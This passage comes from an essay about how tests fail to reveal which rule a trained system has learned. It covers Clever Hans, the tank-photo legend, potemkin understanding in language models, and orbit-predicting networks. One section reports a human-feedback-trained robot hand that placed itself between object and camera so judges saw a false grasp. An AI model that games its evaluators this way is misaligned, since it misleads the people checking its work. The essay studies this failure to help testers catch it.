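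If the rules lead to the same behavior in every test situation, a perfect score doesn't change the odds between them, however many trials there are. This is how a robot policy trained without seeing its instructions could score 99.6% on one of LIBERO's suites.

### The horse that watched its questioner

Teachers easily overlook such gaps because they know what their demonstrations are meant to teach. A trainer who guides a robot arm to red blocks is thinking about color and may never notice that the blocks are always on the left. The trainer often chooses the tests too, and is likely to keep the blocks on the left.

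The best-known case of a convincing performance hiding a misunderstanding is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, a man named von Osten, taught him with methods meant for children, including a counting frame. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he seemed able to add, read, name the day of the week for a given date and recognise musical notes. Hans also answered other people's questions, so von Osten was evidently not signalling to him on purpose.

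In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with questions whose answers the questioner knew and questions whose answers nobody present knew. With number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer. He also named the right day for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was present and happened to know those four answers.

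Pfungst then investigated how the answers reached Hans. He put blinders on the horse and recorded whether it could see the questioner.

| Could Hans see the questioner? | Correct with large blinders | Correct with small blinders |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89% of 56 trials | 82% of 44 trials |
| Unclear | 18% of 11 trials | 72% of 39 trials |
| No | 6% of 35 trials | 24% of 25 trials |

Hans wore the blinders both when he scored 89% and when he scored 6%, so discomfort does not explain his failures. The small blinders show how a weak test can mislead. In some trials it was unclear whether Hans could see, and von Osten counted these as trials in which the horse could not. Hans therefore appeared to be right 53% of the time without seeing anyone.

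The signals were tiny head movements. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were making these movements, and people who watched Pfungst work with Hans never noticed his either. Pfungst could get whatever answer he liked by making the movements deliberately.

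Von Osten had also run experiments. He believed that Hans could hear questions he spoke only in his head, so he predicted that the horse would fail if the sound was blocked. Hans was wrong in 19 of 20 trials with the sound supposedly blocked, and right in all 28 trials without the block. The results matched his prediction in 47 of 48 trials, but the theory was false. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans often answered correctly with the sound blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst did not even think the question. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. In the failed trials Hans always tapped too many times, which is what would happen if a questioner who expected failure didn't give the signal to stop.

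### Tanks in the woods and a hand in front of a camera

A famous story about neural networks illustrates a similar point, with much weaker evidence. In it, Army researchers train a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network classifies the photographs they held back perfectly but fails on new ones, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

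*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of this story and finds no original report behind any of them. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had learned to detect clouds, shadows or differences in how the film was developed. In some, the network fails even on held-back photographs from the same source, which would suggest that it had memorised its training photographs rather than learned a shortcut.

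The story probably began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. At a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks, he suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this, and the researchers he probably heard had already studied ways to remove overall brightness from their photographs. Fredkin's question was still a good one because he proposed a rival rule that someone could have tested, but over the years people began to repeat it as a finding.

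In a similar story, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. That network existed, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice the problem.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely vary the brightness of training images, and they usually start from networks pretrained on very diverse photographs. These practices are a good reason not to worry much about brightness, but they are less reassuring about cues that nobody thinks to vary, such as the circumstances of the scan, which the hip-fracture network was found to rely on.

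*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips, which is useful when nobody can write down a reward for the task. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach an agent some complex new behaviours. But when OpenAI used human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it appeared to be grasping the object to the people judging the camera image.

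Hans's trainer rewarded correct answers, and those rewards fitted two rules. The people judging the hand rewarded a wrong action, so their feedback was incorrect, not just ambiguous. They knew what a grasp is, but from that camera angle a real grasp and a false one looked alike. More judgements from the same camera would have strengthened the mistake, whereas a second camera at the side would have exposed it. The false grasp did not require any intent to deceive, because training favoured whatever looked right.

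### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to find it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each possible use of the concept as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a keystone if anyone whose *f* agrees with *f*\* on those questions also agrees with it everywhere else.

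A keystone, a set of questions that shows whether a person understands a concept, may not work for language models, which could misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does. A model could then answer every question correctly and still misapply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on these tasks for three of the models and for all seven together.

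| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| All seven | 28 | 40 | 40 |

The published error rate for classifying is 0.55 overall, about twice the raw rate of 28%, because Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled it so that 1 corresponds to random guessing. Random guessing would get half of those questions wrong, so 28% is a poor result.

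They also tested whether models were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. In a further test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. Here o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, grading wrongly 33% of the time compared with 23%.

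*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. It also halves all three error rates, although only the classification rate had been doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with selected examples, not measurements. They have a better answer to the objection that a definition is too easy a test. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with understanding, performance on further examples improved only modestly.

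The objection weakens the claim that no person would make errors like these, but it does not affect the more useful finding that a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that the model could use the concept.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models. Other evidence suggests that newer models' success can still depend on how a problem is worded. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on problems worded in formal terms and in the language of biology. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended answer in every formal case, but the biological wording affected the three Claude models more than the three GPT models. This effect may not always reflect a misunderstanding, since biological wording can bring in relevant background knowledge.

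Scores on standard benchmarks can't settle how much newer models have improved in this respect. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) finds that models' scores often drop when a harder test appears in an area where they had been doing well. The drop may be due to the new test's difficulty, or to old questions that leaked into the training data and inflated the earlier scores. Similarly, scores are weaker evidence of improvement when models have trained on scenarios that resemble the test.

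### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the force.

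Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet instead, reasoning that a network that already worked with forces would learn this easily.

A separate program searched for the formula that best fit the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered the correct law from that method's answers all five times, so the search itself worked.

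The comparison is not quite fair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and the planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions reveal both masses, and got another wrong formula.

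Their experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn only as much as their training requires. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. When they were fine-tuned to reproduce the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Training had only required the networks to track enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

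Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. The masses don't change within a system, so anyone who recognised the numbers as forces could have worked out the others from a single value and the distances. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they may have failed to recognise when to use it.

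*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a partly technical explanation for the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started training with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

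Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time Δ*t*, a planet at position **r** with acceleration **a** moves approximately as follows:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**Δ*t*²

The network can compute **a** from the current position if the sun's mass never changes. The mass was constant in Liu and colleagues' data but varied in Vafa and colleagues' data, where a network limited to two positions could not have computed how strongly each sun pulled. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network would use the force on a new task, which is a harder test than probing.

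The networks with longer histories predicted orbits better, so a tester who chose between the networks by their predictions would pick the one that represented the force less accurately. That choice is sensible for forecasting a planet's position but would be bad for steering a spacecraft, which leaves its ellipse as soon as it fires its engine.

### Tests that separate the rules

Crossing the cues is one of several ways testers can create situations where the intended rule and a suspected rival lead to different actions. A system can fail any of these tests for reasons other than having learned the wrong rule, and testers need to rule those reasons out.

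| Change | Example | Worrying result | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the cues | Put the red block on the right | The robot leaves it | It can't reach that side |
| Remove the instruction | Leave the instruction blank | The robot does the usual task anyway | Only one task makes sense in that scene |
| Move the object | Swap the soup and the butter | The robot goes to the soup's old place | It can't recognise soup from the new angle |
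| Raise the cost of the intended choice | Put the red block behind an obstacle and a blue one in front | The robot takes the blue one | The red one is not worth the trouble |

The intended choice in a demonstration is often also the easy one. A robot that takes whatever is nearest will look as if it has learned to choose red blocks for as long as the red ones are nearest. Placing the red blocks farther away can reveal the difference, but only if the trainer would still want the robot to make the extra effort to reach them. Otherwise, taking the blue block may be the better decision.

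Most of the innocent explanations are about ability, and a control trial can rule them out. A tester can check whether the robot can pick up anything from the right-hand side, just as Pfungst checked that Hans could answer in blinders when he saw the questioner. Pfungst's practice of keeping the answer from everyone present is also worth copying, because the wording of a question to a language model can reveal the answer the tester hopes for, much as a questioner's head movements did to Hans.

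A test that distinguishes the intended rule from a rival needs few trials. If a system that learned the rival rule has a one-in-ten chance of passing each trial where the rules disagree by luck, it has a 1% chance of passing two. Knowing which rivals to test for is harder, because testers can only distinguish between rules they have thought of.

Before Pfungst's experiments, the psychologist Carl Stumpf and others examined Hans and found no deliberate signals and no known kind of unconscious signal. Stumpf told a newspaper that their task was finished once they had established that "no tricks or aids of the traditional sort were being employed". The finding was correct, but they did not know that head movements could serve as an aid.

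Looking inside a network does not remove this limit. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers must already know what to look for when they use a probe. Liu's team could find the ellipses in its network because Kepler had described ellipses four centuries earlier.

Random trials offer some protection against rules that nobody has imagined. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.1% after 3,000 trials. This limit holds whichever rule the system has learned, but only for situations drawn in the same way as the trials. For example, 3,000 trials with red and blue blocks don't show how often a robot that picks up anything in a warm colour will reach for an orange medicine bottle.
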